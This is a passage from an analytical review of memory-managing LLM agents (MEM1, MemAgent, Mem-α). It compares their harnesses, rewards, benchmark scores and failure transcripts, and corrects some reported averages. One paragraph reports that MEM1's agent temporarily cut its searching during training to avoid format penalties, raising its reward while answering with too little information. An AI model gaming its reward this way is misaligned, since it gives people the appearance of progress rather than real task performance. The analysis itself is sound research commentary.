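Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the agent learns to keep its memory use nearly constant even though the reward includes no term for small memory. This is mostly due to the harness, which allows at most two states, two queries and one search result in context at once, whatever the model does. On the project page for *MEM1*, the team acknowledges that this design "forces the agent to continuously integrate, update, and compress knowledge".

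Their own comparisons make it possible to separate the effect of deletion from that of training. Each cell below gives the average number of correct answers per task, followed by the peak number of tokens in view:

| Version | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B, full history | 0.268 / 1,960 | 0.87 / 4,950 | 0.165 / 4,330 |
| Untrained 7B, MEM1's prompt and deletion | 0.262 / 828 | 0.97 / 1,180 | 0.396 / 1,330 |
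| MEM1 | 0.709 / 640 | 1.87 / 801 | 1.97 / 1,040 |
| Untrained 14B, full history | 0.732 / 1,560 | 1.55 / 4,470 | 0.567 / 3,840 |

With 16 questions, MEM1's peak token count is 3,290 lower than that of the untrained 7B model with its full history. The prompt and deletion alone account for 3,000 tokens of that reduction, or 91%. With two questions, they account for 86% of the reduction.

Training may have contributed the rest. The harness limits how many states the model sees but not how long each state can be, so a trained agent could have written longer and longer notes. Instead, MEM1's peak is a little over a fifth below the untrained model's with both two questions and 16. It still grows by about 60% between the two, though the longer list of questions may account for some of that. Zhou and colleagues call the memory constant in the 2025 abstract, but in the abstract of the later conference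 version they write, more accurately, of a "near constant context size".

The prompt also requires the agent to update a "cumulative, concise summary" on every turn. It describes this summary as persistent memory and requires it to include all essential information from the previous summary and the latest results. An agent that merges its old state with a new search result is therefore following its instructions.

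For question answering, the agent earns one point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one and nothing for the quality of its notes. If it breaks the answer format or lists the wrong number of answers, the whole attempt scores 0. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a 1-point penalty for incorrect formatting. The agent learned faster but ended up worse, averaging 0.466 correct answers on two-question tasks instead of 0.709, and its peak token use fell from 640 to 515. They suspect that the penalty discouraged the agent from exploring better ways to reason. If so, the penalty also made the notes shorter and less useful.

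### Eight behaviours called emergent

Zhou and colleagues examined the trained agent's transcripts on two-question tasks and picked out eight behaviours that they call emergent. They sort these into behaviours for handling several questions, behaviours to do with memory, and general search strategies:

| Behaviour | Group | Related instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps separate notes for each question | Several questions | One summary; a separate answer for each question |
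| Moves to the easier question when stuck | Several questions | None |
| Picks out key facts and uses them in the next query | Memory | Keep essential information |
| Judges whether a new fact matters before updating its notes | Memory | Keep the summary concise and essential |
| Checks an earlier belief with a new search | Search | None |
| Breaks a hard question into steps | Search | Use iterative reasoning |
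| Uses one result to decide the next search | Search | Use iterative reasoning |
| Broadens a query that was too specific | Search | Use keywords or a short phrase |

The four search strategies are poor evidence about memory. Zhou and colleagues note that studies of two other trained search agents, Search-R1 and DeepResearcher, also report checking, planning and iterative searching. Those agents keep their whole history in view, so an agent can learn these habits without having its past deleted.

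Selective updating is about memory, but the prompt covers both this and picking out key facts by requiring a concise summary of essential information. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to keep separate notes for each question, but it does require a final list with one answer per question, which would give the agent good reason to arrange its notes the same way.

Switching to the easier question is the best candidate for a strategy that the training setup didn't specify. The prompt limits each search to one question but gives no advice about when to give up on one, and the reward has no term for switching. The turn counter may encourage it, since an agent with two turns left has reason to try the question it can still answer. Switching is mainly a choice about where to search, though the notes help by recording which question has stalled.

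It is harder to tell whether the model already did these things before training. MEM1 starts from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training to follow instructions, while the untrained model in the comparisons is the instruction-tuned version. Zhou and colleagues publish no excerpts from either model's notes to compare with MEM1's. The base model would be awkward to compare anyway, because only about 55% of its actions were valid early in training. The instruction-tuned model follows the format better and would be a fairer test of what the prompt alone can produce.

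Larger models show some of these habits without such training. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models a similar instruction to keep updating a written summary while playing guessing games and diagnosing customers' problems. In some games, the summaries stopped growing or shrank as the models ruled out possibilities. DeepSeek R1 kept compact notes in two of the guessing games, while Gemini copied every answer word for word. A prompt can therefore make a strong model update its summary selectively, although a 7-billion-parameter model might still need training to do it well.

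The evidence for the eight behaviours is also a set of selected excerpts, generally one for each. Neither the discussion nor the appendix gives a count of how often any of them occurs. As with Memory-R1's edits, showing that training produced a habit such as switching questions would require counts from before and after training. Showing that switching helps would also require comparing scores, because it might just mean giving up too early.

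WebShop could have provided a cleaner test. The printed WebShop prompt describes the shop and the available actions but contains no request for a summary, although Zhou and colleagues say it keeps the gist of the memory instructions. If the printed prompt is complete, any useful notes the agent carried from page to page would be much harder to attribute to its instructions. But all the published excerpts come from question answering, so they don't show what notes the agent kept in WebShop.

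### What training added

Training greatly improved the agent's answers. With the same prompt and the same deletion, the untrained model averages 0.262 correct answers per two-question task and MEM1 averages 0.709. Deletion alone makes almost no difference on these tasks, since the untrained model scores 0.268 with its full history. On 16-question tasks, deletion raises the untrained model's score from 0.165 to 0.396. So training accounts for most of the gain in correct answers, while most of the saving in tokens comes from the harness.

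It is less clear how much of this gain comes from better notes. The agent also learned to write better queries, read search results and give answers short enough for exact match. Search-R1, which trains a model to search without any deletion, scores 0.445 on single Wikipedia questions. MEM1 scores 0.405, and the untrained model with MEM1's prompt and deletion scores 0.287. Training can evidently produce a gain this large on short tasks without teaching an agent what to discard.

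A fairer control would train two agents on the same two-question tasks, one with deletion and one with its full history. Lidayan and colleagues did roughly this while developing ABBEL, in which the model writes its notes and chooses its next action in separate steps. They also reimplemented MEM1 and trained an agent that kept its full history. On tasks with 16 questions, the version of ABBEL with a penalty for long notes answered about 40% more questions correctly than MEM1 and used a third less memory. It did not differ significantly from the full-history agent.

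Much of MEM1's lead over Search-R1 and DeepResearcher on long tasks probably comes from having practised on tasks with more than one question. Both of those agents keep their history, and in Zhou and colleagues' comparison they get far worse as the number of questions grows. Search-R1 gets only 0.009 answers right out of 16. But both had trained on one question at a time. The full-history agent, which had trained on two questions at a time, coped with 16 without deleting anything.

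Training by imitation did much worse than reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the model to copy GPT-4o's transcripts in MEM1's format. It scored 0.302 on single questions, barely above the untrained model's 0.287, and 0.433 on two-question tasks. Its score fell to 0.088 with six questions, and with 16 it answered none correctly. In Memory-R1, by contrast, copying GPT-5 achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement in judge score.

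Imitation doesn't always lead to this collapse. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate transcripts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and it answered 1.048 out of 16 questions correctly under MEM1's protocol. They then trained it further with PPO on two-question tasks. Its score on two questions rose from 0.469 to 0.658, but its score on 16 fell to 0.442. The imitation data covered a mixture of task lengths, so training only on short tasks may have made the model worse at long ones. Reinforcement learning on two-question tasks therefore doesn't reliably produce MEM1's ability to handle 16, at least in a smaller model with a different starting point.

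Training did make the agent search less for a while. Zhou and colleagues tracked valid searches throughout training and found that they dropped sharply around step 150 while the reward kept rising, apparently because fewer searches gave the agent fewer chances to break the format. This shortcut left the agent answering with too little information. After about step 200, it began searching more again, and the reward rose faster. The drop in searching is better documented than any of the eight behaviours, because nobody instructed the agent to avoid searching and the training curves show the change directly.

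### Sixteen questions in twenty turns

Zhou and colleagues' headline result is that MEM1 performs 3.5 times as well as a model twice its size. With 16 questions, it gives 1.97 correct answers on average and the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gives 0.567. The comparison is accurate, but much of the ratio comes from the larger model's collapse, since that model had managed 1.55 with only eight questions. MEM1's own results look less impressive as a share of the questions asked:

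| Questions | Correct answers | Share correct | Searches available per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.709 | 35% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 23% | 2.4 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 12% | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of questions from eight to 16 adds a tenth of a correct answer, and the real gain may be smaller. A table in the paper's appendix gives 1.90 correct answers for 16 questions, and Liu and colleagues report 1.860 for eight questions and 1.883 for 16. MEM1 keeps working on long tasks where other agents fail, but it seems to get no more than about two answers right.

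The plateau could come from forgetting, which is the more obvious explanation, or from the turn limit. With 16 questions, the agent has to carry more partial answers through more rewrites, and it can lose any of them. But the limit is 20 turns for both eight and 16 questions, so the number of searches available per question halves, and the share of correct answers also falls by almost exactly half. The last column of the table assumes that the agent uses every turn but the last for a search. Even an agent with a perfect memory would answer about the same number of questions if it were limited to the same number of searches.

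However, the turn limit can't explain the earlier decline. The agent has about 2.5 searches per question when given two questions and 2.4 when given eight, yet its share of correct answers falls from 35% to 23%.

The timings also suggest that the agent may not use all its turns. With two questions, it has at most 6 turns and takes 6.49 seconds on average, or at least 1.1 seconds per turn. With 16 questions, it takes 8.70 seconds, which is enough for roughly eight turns if each takes about as long. An agent trained with only 6 turns might well stop early when it has 20. This estimate is rough because Zhou and colleagues ran ten attempts at once and don't report how many turns the agent used.

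Other agents do better than MEM1 on the same tasks. The agent that Liu and colleagues trained with PPO and guidance from a larger model gets 2.43 answers right with 16 questions. It takes 21.14 seconds with 16 questions and 5.91 seconds with two, which would fit its using far more of its turns on the longer task. Extra turns aren't sufficient, though, because their agent trained with PPO alone also takes much longer on 16 questions but does badly. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also reports improvements over MEM1, with larger gains at eight and 16 questions.

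ABBEL's results give a rough idea of how much forgetting could matter. Lidayan and colleagues kept the 20-step limit, and their results show that an agent can give at least 40% more correct answers than MEM1 within it. MEM1 gives 1.97 correct answers out of 16, so that is about 0.8 more. Their full-history agent, which deletes nothing, did not do significantly better than ABBEL. Poor notes may therefore explain about one of MEM1's failures, with most of the other 13 due to other causes, such as unsuccessful searches or too few searches. Even that one failure may not be due entirely to forgetting. MEM1's internal states were much longer than ABBEL's notes because they included the reasoning behind each conclusion, and Lidayan and colleagues suggest that shorter notes may be easier to reason from.

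The scoring rule is another possible explanation. An agent that answers three questions correctly but lists 15 answers instead of 16 scores 0 for the whole task, and miscounting is presumably more likely with a long list than with two items. Transcripts would distinguish most of these explanations. If a correct answer appears in one internal state but not in a later one, the agent forgot it. If it never appears, the agent never found it, and raising the limit to 40 turns would show whether it needed more time.

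## How MemAgent learned what to keep when every note is overwritten

MEM1 rewrites its notes at most 20 times in a task. MemAgent keeps notes in a similar way while it reads a long document, but its longest test documents need about 700 rewrites, and any of them could drop the fact the model needs. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and ByteDance trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to read this way. Yu and colleagues published a revised version with somewhat different scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

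### Reading with a question in hand

The harness cuts the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens and gives them to the model in order. At each step, the model sees the question, the next chunk and its current notes, and it writes a complete new set of notes:

$$m_k = \pi_\theta(q, c_k, m_{k-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c_k$ is the current chunk and $m_{k-1}$ is the previous notes. The harness then discards the old notes and the chunk. After the last chunk, the model answers using only the question and the final notes.

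The notes can take up at most 1,024 tokens, which is also the limit on what the model can write in one step, so any remarks about the chunk use up space that facts could have filled. Because the notes never grow, the work increases only in proportion to the document's length, but the process is still slow. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, ran an untrained 14-billion-parameter model through this procedure and needed about 225 seconds per question for documents of 896,000 tokens. At that speed, a document of 3.5 million tokens would take nearly 15 minutes.

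Unlike Memory-R1's manager, MemAgent's model sees the question at every step, so it can keep the information relevant to it. But the notes then serve only that question, and MemAgent would have to reread the whole document to answer another.

Overwriting can be much less reliable when the useful information is not an answer. In web-browsing tests for *AMBER* (2026), an overwrite memory still contained a website's error message after two steps in only 25.6% of attempts.

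MemAgent's prompt instructs the model to add information that helps to answer the question, "while retaining all relevant details from the previous memory". The model therefore didn't have to discover through training that it should keep useful notes. But models can differ in how reliably they follow this instruction, and even a small difference matters a great deal over 700 rewrites.

### One score for every rewrite

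Yu and colleagues built their main training set from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They mixed the relevant articles with irrelevant ones to make documents of 200 articles, or about 28,000 tokens. They also removed about half of the questions because an untrained 7-billion-parameter model could answer them without any document. In the revised version, they added a second stage of training with harder questions and documents of up to 60,000 tokens.

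The only reward is for a correct final answer. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, makes 16 attempts at each question and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

This is advantage broadcasting in its simplest form, with the same advantage for every set of notes and for the final answer.

The formula leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it gives rare successes less extra weight. A lone success among 16 attempts has about twice the advantage of a success when half the attempts succeed (0.94 against 0.5). Under standard GRPO, it would have nearly four times as much (3.87 against 1).

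The notes influence training far more than the answer does, because each token counts equally and the notes contain many more tokens. If an attempt has six sets of notes with 300 tokens each and an answer of 30 tokens, the notes make up 98% of the tokens used for training. Most of the text in the notes may well be copied from the previous set. In successful attempts, the evidence is usually copied from each set of notes to the next until the end, so even this crude reward should favour careful copying.

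### How reliable does the copying have to be?

Suppose that each rewrite loses a particular fact with probability $p$, whatever happened at earlier rewrites. The fact then survives $n$ rewrites with probability $(1-p)^n$. Documents of 60,000, 900,000 and 3.5 million tokens need 12, 180 and 700 rewrites:

| Chance of loss per rewrite | Survives 12 | Survives 180 | Survives 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 99.8% | 97% | 90% |
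| 0.1% | 98.8% | 84% | 50% |
| 1% | 89% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

For a fact at the start of the longest test document to have a 90% chance of surviving to the end, each rewrite can have only about a 0.015% chance of losing it. A model with a 1% chance of losing it at each rewrite would do fairly well on the longest training documents but fail almost completely on the longest test documents.

Training does little to reward the model for becoming as reliable as the longest documents require. Cutting the chance of losing a fact from 0.1% to 0.015% per rewrite saves about one fact in a hundred over 12 rewrites, which would barely change the reward. Over 700 rewrites, the same improvement saves 40 in a hundred. If MemAgent still works at 3.5 million tokens, it has become more reliable than its training documents required. Perhaps reliability rises sharply once a model learns to copy its notes word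 for word, because it may then rarely make a mistake, whereas rephrasing can lose something each time.

The assumption that rewrites are independent is probably wrong. A model is likely to copy an obvious answer more reliably than a fact whose use is unclear, and one careless summary can erase several facts at once. Li and colleagues provide some evidence by measuring retention, the share of questions for which the final notes contain the correct answer, among those for which the notes contained it at any point. An untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model retained 84% of answers at 112,000 tokens, 89% at 448,000 and 78% at 896,000. If the model lost facts at a constant rate and answers were spread evenly through the documents, 78% at the longest length would imply about 97% at the shortest. This model apparently loses some facts quickly and keeps the others for a long time, so the table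 is useful mainly as a guide to the scale of the problem.

### What happened at 3.5 million tokens

Yu and colleagues tested MemAgent on 128 HotpotQA questions and made the documents longer by adding irrelevant articles. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the untrained note-taker's results from Li and colleagues:

| Version | 7K tokens | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7B | 81.25 | 79.69 | 74.22 | 71.88 |
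| MemAgent, 14B | 80.47 | 81.25 | 75.78 | 71.09 |
| Untrained 14B, same procedure | 62.24 | 42.19 | 21.62 | Not tested |
| Untrained 14B, search for eight articles | 78.12 | 76.56 | 74.22 | 64.84 |

The 7-billion-parameter agent answers 104 of the 128 questions correctly when the document is 7,000 tokens long and 92 when it is 3.5 million. Losing 12 answers on a document 500 times longer is impressive, but the September 2025 version of the paper is generous in calling the result "almost lossless". Its abstract puts the loss at less than 5%, while its table shows drops of 5.5 points for the larger model and 10.9 for the smaller one.

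Yu and colleagues found that the decline is much steeper without training, and figures from Li and colleagues help explain why. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model wrote the correct answer into its notes about equally often at every length, but its retention of that answer fell below 30% at 896,000 tokens.

Training seems to have made the model better at both finding evidence and keeping it in its notes. On 7,000-token inputs, the model rewrites its notes only twice, so it has little chance to forget. The trained 14-billion-parameter model still scores 18 points higher than the untrained one, presumably because it has become better at recognising evidence and phrasing answers. At 896,000 tokens, the lead is 54 points, and most of the additional 36 points probably come from keeping notes intact.

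If lost notes caused the whole decline and the evidence was equally likely to appear anywhere, the scores give a rough estimate of how often a rewrite loses the evidence. The estimate is about 1.5% for the untrained model, based on its scores up to 896,000 tokens. For the trained model it is about 0.07%, or 0.04% using its result at 3.5 million tokens. The two teams' set-ups differed (Li and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens of notes in this comparison), but a difference of more than 20 times is too large to dismiss. Counting how often answers disappear from the trained model's notes would be a more direct test.

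Some models copy fairly well without this training. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model retained 78% at 896,000 tokens, far more than the 14-billion-parameter model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-120b retained only 36%. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the smaller Qwen model to copy reliably, or greatly strengthened that ability, but other models may already have much of it.

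### Reading everything or searching for eight articles

The last row of the table comes from a much simpler retrieval system, in which software finds the eight articles most similar to the question and an untrained model reads only those. Up to 896,000 tokens, the larger MemAgent is at most a few points ahead of this system, and at 224,000 tokens it is slightly behind, although Yu and colleagues conclude that trained memory outperforms retrieval. MemAgent's lead is clearer at 3.5 million tokens, where it gets eight more questions right.

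A second comparison, on five sets of questions from a benchmark called LongBench, appears to contain an arithmetic error. The paper reports an average of 39.42 for the best 14-billion-parameter retrieval system, against 51.0 for MemAgent. But that system's five scores add up to 236.5, an average of 47.3. The retrieval systems' totals seem to have been divided by six instead of five. With the averages corrected, MemAgent's lead is under 4 points for the larger model and above 11 for the smaller one.

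How much accuracy declines with length also depends on the questions. In *Look Back to Reason Forward*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter MemAgent on collections of 50 to 6,400 articles. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8% on HotpotQA questions, and from 61.7% to 44.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset it was not trained on. The model may be worse at judging which facts to keep when the questions are less familiar. If training had only taught it to copy anything it wrote down, the two declines should have been more alike.

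Documents whose facts change are even harder. *MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on material such as successive revisions of Wikipedia articles, and some of the questions were about what an earlier version contained. MemAgent had the best average, at 33.4%.

### More room for notes

Giving MemAgent a larger memory didn't improve its average score on LongBench. Yu and colleagues tested memories of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and shortened the chunks as the memory grew, so that the model always read about 6,000 tokens at a time. When the memory quadrupled, the average fell slightly, from 51.0 to 48.5 for the larger model and from 48.2 to 45.3 for the smaller one. The shorter chunks may have contributed to the drop, because they force the model to rewrite its notes more often.

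That side effect makes the results useful for judging how reliably the model copies its notes. In another set of tests, the model had to find and reproduce a number or a 36-character code from a long text. At 512,000 tokens, the smallest memory requires about 100 rewrites and the largest about 270. The larger model scored 98.18% with the smallest memory and 97.92% with the largest, so more than doubling the rewrites made almost no difference. If every failure with the largest memory came from a lost note, and the number or code was equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the chance of losing the note was about 1.6 in 10,000 per rewrite. That is close to the rate needed for 90% survival over 700 rewrites.

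These tests are easier than most real reading because little else in the text looks like the answer. They are good evidence that a trained model can copy a short string hundreds of times, but they don't require it to decide which of 50 plausible facts to keep.

### Moving the evidence

The scores for different lengths don't separate early evidence from late evidence. A more direct test of whether MemAgent protects facts from being overwritten would vary the position of the evidence in documents of the same length, because the earlier a fact appears, the more rewrites it has to survive.

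Such a test would need many questions to detect small differences. Yu and colleagues used 128 questions at each length. With that many at each position and an accuracy near 80%, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions at each position would reduce this uncertainty, but measuring the reduction would require comparing results question by question.

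A test of this size could therefore detect a collapse in accuracy for early evidence but could easily miss a modest decline. Its sensitivity also depends on the length of the document. A model that loses 1% of its facts at each rewrite still keeps 94% of those from the beginning after six rewrites, and the drop in accuracy would be too small to distinguish from noise. After 700 rewrites, it would keep almost none of them, and 128 questions would be more than enough to detect the loss.

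Even a precise test would have trouble isolating the effect of overwriting, because the position of a fact affects more than the number of rewrites it must survive. Early facts go through more rewrites, but they enter nearly empty notes, while late facts may have to compete for space in full ones. These effects could cancel out and produce similar accuracy at every position. Accuracy would also depend on whether the model noticed the evidence at all, and only by reading the notes can we tell whether it wrote a fact down and lost it later.

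### Pizza chains and a missing headquarters

Yu and colleagues print several sets of the model's notes. In their main example, the question is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk has nothing about the film, but it mentions Ghost, a pair of Swedish music producers based in New York City. The model recognises that this doesn't answer the question but stores it anyway, and keeps it after reading an irrelevant second chunk. From the third chunk, the model records that the director is Adriana Trigiani and that she is based in Greenwich Village. Its notes then stay the same until it answers correctly.

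Yu and colleagues identify three learned abilities from this example: storing potentially relevant material, updating the notes as soon as a match appears, and ignoring irrelevant text. They say these behaviours "emerge as text generation abilities reinforced through RL". The prompt already covers the second and third, since it requires the model to add helpful information and keep relevant details.

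Storing near matches is a better candidate for an unspecified strategy. Under the prompt, the model should store information that helps answer the question, but it keeps an entry right after writing that the entry is no direct help. The reward has no term for this. But we can't tell whether training produced the habit without the untrained model's notes on the same document, and one example can't show how common the habit is.

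The same habit contributes to one of the failures in the appendix. The agent has to find the headquarters of a company that once employed the Indian singer Sachin Warrier. Long before the document mentions him, the agent fills its notes with the headquarters of other companies, including a Canadian pizza chain and a car-parts manufacturer. At step 289, it reads the correct answer, that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. On the next step, it adds the company to the end of its list, runs out of space and cuts the entry off before the word "Mumbai".

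At step 317, the agent shortens its notes. The shortened version includes a sentence that places "the company's" headquarters in Faridabad without naming the company, and the agent wrongly takes the company to be Tata. When it learns at step 433 that Warrier worked for Tata, it concludes that the answer is Faridabad. Because a false fact had replaced the lost one, the agent had no sign that anything was missing.

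Storing near matches probably does little harm on the training documents. If one article in 50 mentions a company's headquarters, a document of 200 articles has four such articles, and the notes can easily hold all four mentions. A document of 6,400 articles has 128. An agent that learned on short documents to save anything similar to the answer would then run out of room on long ones, even if it copied its existing notes perfectly.

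Another failure is weaker evidence of a fault in the agent. The agent was asked how many people live in the "country" that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. It gave the population of the United States, but the reference answer is 9,984, the population of Brown County, Kansas. Yu and colleagues attribute the agent's answer to a bias towards its first interpretation. However, "country" is almost certainly a typing error for "county", and the agent's interpretation was reasonable. The agent also succeeded in copying the relevant fact forward, since the sentence it wrote at the first step, placing the lake in Brown County, is still in its notes at step 728.

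In the remaining example, the agent must name the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. At step 143, it reads that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of the actor Bill Murray. It doesn't yet know who the guest stars are, so it remarks that the fact isn't directly relevant and leaves it out of its list. It does keep an entry about a racing driver who has a younger brother. At step 215, it learns that Doyle-Murray was a guest star, but by then the notes no longer mention his brother.

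The fact became relevant only after the agent had discarded it, so better copying wouldn't have prevented this mistake. The agent's notes at step 143 included its remark about the Murrays, but a later rewrite removed it. Shi and colleagues later built an agent that can search its old notes. Such a search could in principle have recovered the name.

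## How Mem-α learned to divide information among several stores

MemAgent sees the question first, so it can compare every fact with it. The agent in *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, September 2025) reads the whole text before anyone asks a question, so it has to keep material that could answer dozens of questions. It also has three stores for that material. Wang and colleagues argue that the memories in earlier trained systems, including Memory-R1, are too simple for long stories or sets of rules. More complex memories already existed, but small models couldn't manage them from instructions alone, so the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to manage one.

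### Three stores and a stream of text

Core memory is a single paragraph of at most 512 tokens that is always in the agent's context. The agent can change it only by rewriting it in full. Semantic memory is a list of separate facts, such as who wrote *Harry Potter*, and episodic memory is a list of events with timestamps. The agent can insert, update or delete entries in both lists.

The text arrives in chunks, formatted as conversations. For each chunk, the agent makes one or more tool calls to change its memory. After the last chunk, a keyword search fetches entries from the two lists for each question, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, answers from those entries and the core paragraph. Training changes neither the search nor the larger model, so any improvement must come from what the agent wrote to memory.

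*Mem-T* (2026), which describes another memory agent, points out that when an agent writes notes before it knows the questions, most of those questions have nothing to do with any particular note. Mem-α eases this problem by testing each memory with many questions, around 100 for most kinds of training text. Losing one fact then lowers the score slightly instead of determining the result of the whole attempt.

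The questions are more predictable than this set-up suggests, though. A list of labelled examples always leads to questions about labels, and a book chapter to a request for a summary. The agent could learn a separate habit for each kind of text without learning to judge importance in general. *CMI-Mem*, by a different team (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), raises the related objection that a model trained on question answering may learn to store what the sampled questions need and have little reason to keep anything else.

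### What each reward term pays for

The reward for the agent's writes at step $t$ has four terms:

$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}$$

| Term | What it measures | Behaviour it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | Share of questions answered correctly from the final memory | Keeping what the questions need |
| $r_{2,t}$ | Share of the step's tool calls that run without error | Using the tools correctly |
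| $r_3$ | 1 minus the memory's length divided by the input's length | Writing less |
| $r_{4,t}$ | Share of the step's writes that Qwen3-32B judges valid for their store | Putting suitable content in each store |

The answer and size terms depend on the final memory, so they have the same value for every step in an attempt. The other two terms are process rewards, which have a separate value for each step. Wang and colleagues train with GRPO but drop its penalty for diverging from the original model, which leaves the agent freer to change its behavior.

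The size weight $\beta$ is 0.05. Wang and colleagues give two values for the content weight $\gamma$, 1 in their description of the experiments and 0.1 in their ablations. The ablation with 0.1 has the same scores as the main result, so the main result probably used 0.1.

The size term rewards a short memory, and the prompt also tells the agent to be concise, so keeping memory short can't count as a strategy that training left unspecified. But the reward for brevity is small. Cutting 2,000 tokens from the notes on a 10,000-token text adds 0.01, as much as answering one more question in a hundred correctly. Even an empty memory would get only 0.05 from the size term.

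The tool-call term addresses the basic problem of models calling tools incorrectly. When Wang and colleagues tried Qwen3-8B, it kept calling a store "semantic_memory", but the tool accepted only "semantic". They changed the tool to accept the longer name, but Qwen3-8B still earned lower rewards than the 4-billion-parameter model, so they kept the smaller one.

### Scores on short and long texts

The training set has 562 texts from eight datasets, covering documents, personal conversations, labelled examples and book chapters. None is longer than 30,000 tokens. The longest test text, from the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, has 474,000 tokens.

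The table gives the average score and the average number of tokens in memory. The first two rows are for models that used Mem-α's stores and prompt but had none of its training.

| Version | Validation texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 0.39 / 3.9K | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 / 4.8K | Not reported |
| Mem-α | 0.62 / 7.9K | 0.59 / 129K |
| Search for two chunks of the original text | 0.57 / 11.3K | 0.53 / 207K |
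| Qwen3-32B reading up to 32,000 tokens | 0.59 / 10.8K | 0.48 / 33K |

These scores are recalculated from the results on individual datasets because some of the printed averages are wrong. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.642 for Mem-α on the validation texts, where its seven scores average 0.619, and 0.502 for simple search on the test texts, where its nine scores average 0.532. With the averages corrected, Mem-α leads simple search by about 5 points on the validation texts and 6 on the test texts.

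Mem-α's validation scores are probably a little inflated, since the team used them to choose which version of the model to keep. The test, MemoryAgentBench, also isn't entirely new to the model, because Wang and colleagues adapted two of their training datasets from it, although they made the texts much shorter.

Still, the agent handles long texts well. On the 474,000-token text, which requires combining facts from several documents, it scores 0.68, compared with 0.45 for simple search. This differs from MemAgent's achievement at 3.5 million tokens because Mem-α's agent doesn't have to copy its list entries forward at every step.

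MemAgent and MEM1 score only 0.20 and 0.07 on the test in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for structured memory, but the two systems hadn't trained for these conditions. They received a description of the task instead of the question, and MemAgent had to prepare for up to 100 questions in about 1,000 tokens of notes. A better comparison would be an agent trained on the same texts with one long unstructured list as its memory.

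### Training made the memory longer

On the validation texts, the untrained model stores about 36% as many tokens as it reads. After training, it stores 73%. Wang and colleagues claim that Mem-α reduces memory by approximately 50% compared with storing the original text, but their tables show reductions of 27% on the validation set and 38% on the test set.

On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, the trained agent stores 10,100 tokens from a 10,600-token text. Keeping nearly everything is sensible because there is about one question for every 110 tokens. On NLU, a set of labelled requests to a digital assistant, the memory is slightly longer than the input.

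This growth is a better candidate than any saving in space for a strategy the agent learned without being told to. The harness doesn't require long notes, the prompt includes advice to keep them short, the size term rewards short ones, and the untrained model wrote half as much. The agent apparently learned that it answered fewer questions correctly when it followed the advice to be brief.

Two details weaken the case. A failed tool call stores nothing, so some of the growth may come from calls that used to fail and now succeed, and no ablation removes the tool-call reward term to test this. The prompt also gives a format for storing each example with its label, so an agent that copies every labelled example is following instructions.

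### A higher price for memory

Wang and colleagues also trained versions with other size weights, keeping $\gamma$ at 0.1:

| Size weight $\beta$ | Validation: score / tokens | Test: score / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 / 7.9K | 0.58 / 127K |
| 0.05 (Mem-α) | 0.62 / 7.9K | 0.59 / 129K |
| 0.2 | 0.51 / 4.7K | 0.38 / 86K |
| 0.4 | 0.51 / 3.9K | 0.37 / 55K |

At the chosen weight, the size term has almost no effect on the averages. The clearest exception is book chapters, where it cuts the memory from 4,500 tokens to 2,200 without lowering the score. At a weight of 0.2, the memory shrinks by about 40% on validation, but accuracy falls sharply.

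Most of that loss comes from tasks in which the agent reads labelled examples and then has to label new ones. On the test texts, the damage depends heavily on how many categories there are:

| Dataset | Categories | $\beta$ = 0.05 | $\beta$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Coarse | 6 | 0.71 / 120K | 0.81 / 3K |
| TREC-Fine | 50 | 0.41 / 123K | 0.28 / 3K |
| NLU | 68 | 0.71 / 142K | 0.27 / 3K |
| Banking77 | 77 | 0.70 / 133K | 0.02 / 5K |
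| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.73 / 18K | 0.14 / 1K |

The prompt lets the agent remember such material either by copying examples into semantic memory or by summarising the rules for each category in core memory. A few sentences can describe six kinds of question quite well but can't distinguish 77 kinds of banking request. The higher size weight probably pushed the agent from copying examples towards writing rules. On the validation version of TREC-Coarse, its whole memory averages about 400 tokens, which would fit in the core paragraph.

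The agent seems to have applied this habit even where doing so reduced its reward. On the validation version of TREC-Coarse, raising the weight to 0.2 lowers accuracy by 0.11, but the shorter memory gets about 0.18 more from the size term than the longer one would, which is a net gain. On NLU, accuracy falls by 0.48 and the size term adds only about 0.19. An agent that adjusted its notes to each dataset would have kept the NLU examples, so this one may have learned a single rule for anything that looked like a list of labelled examples.

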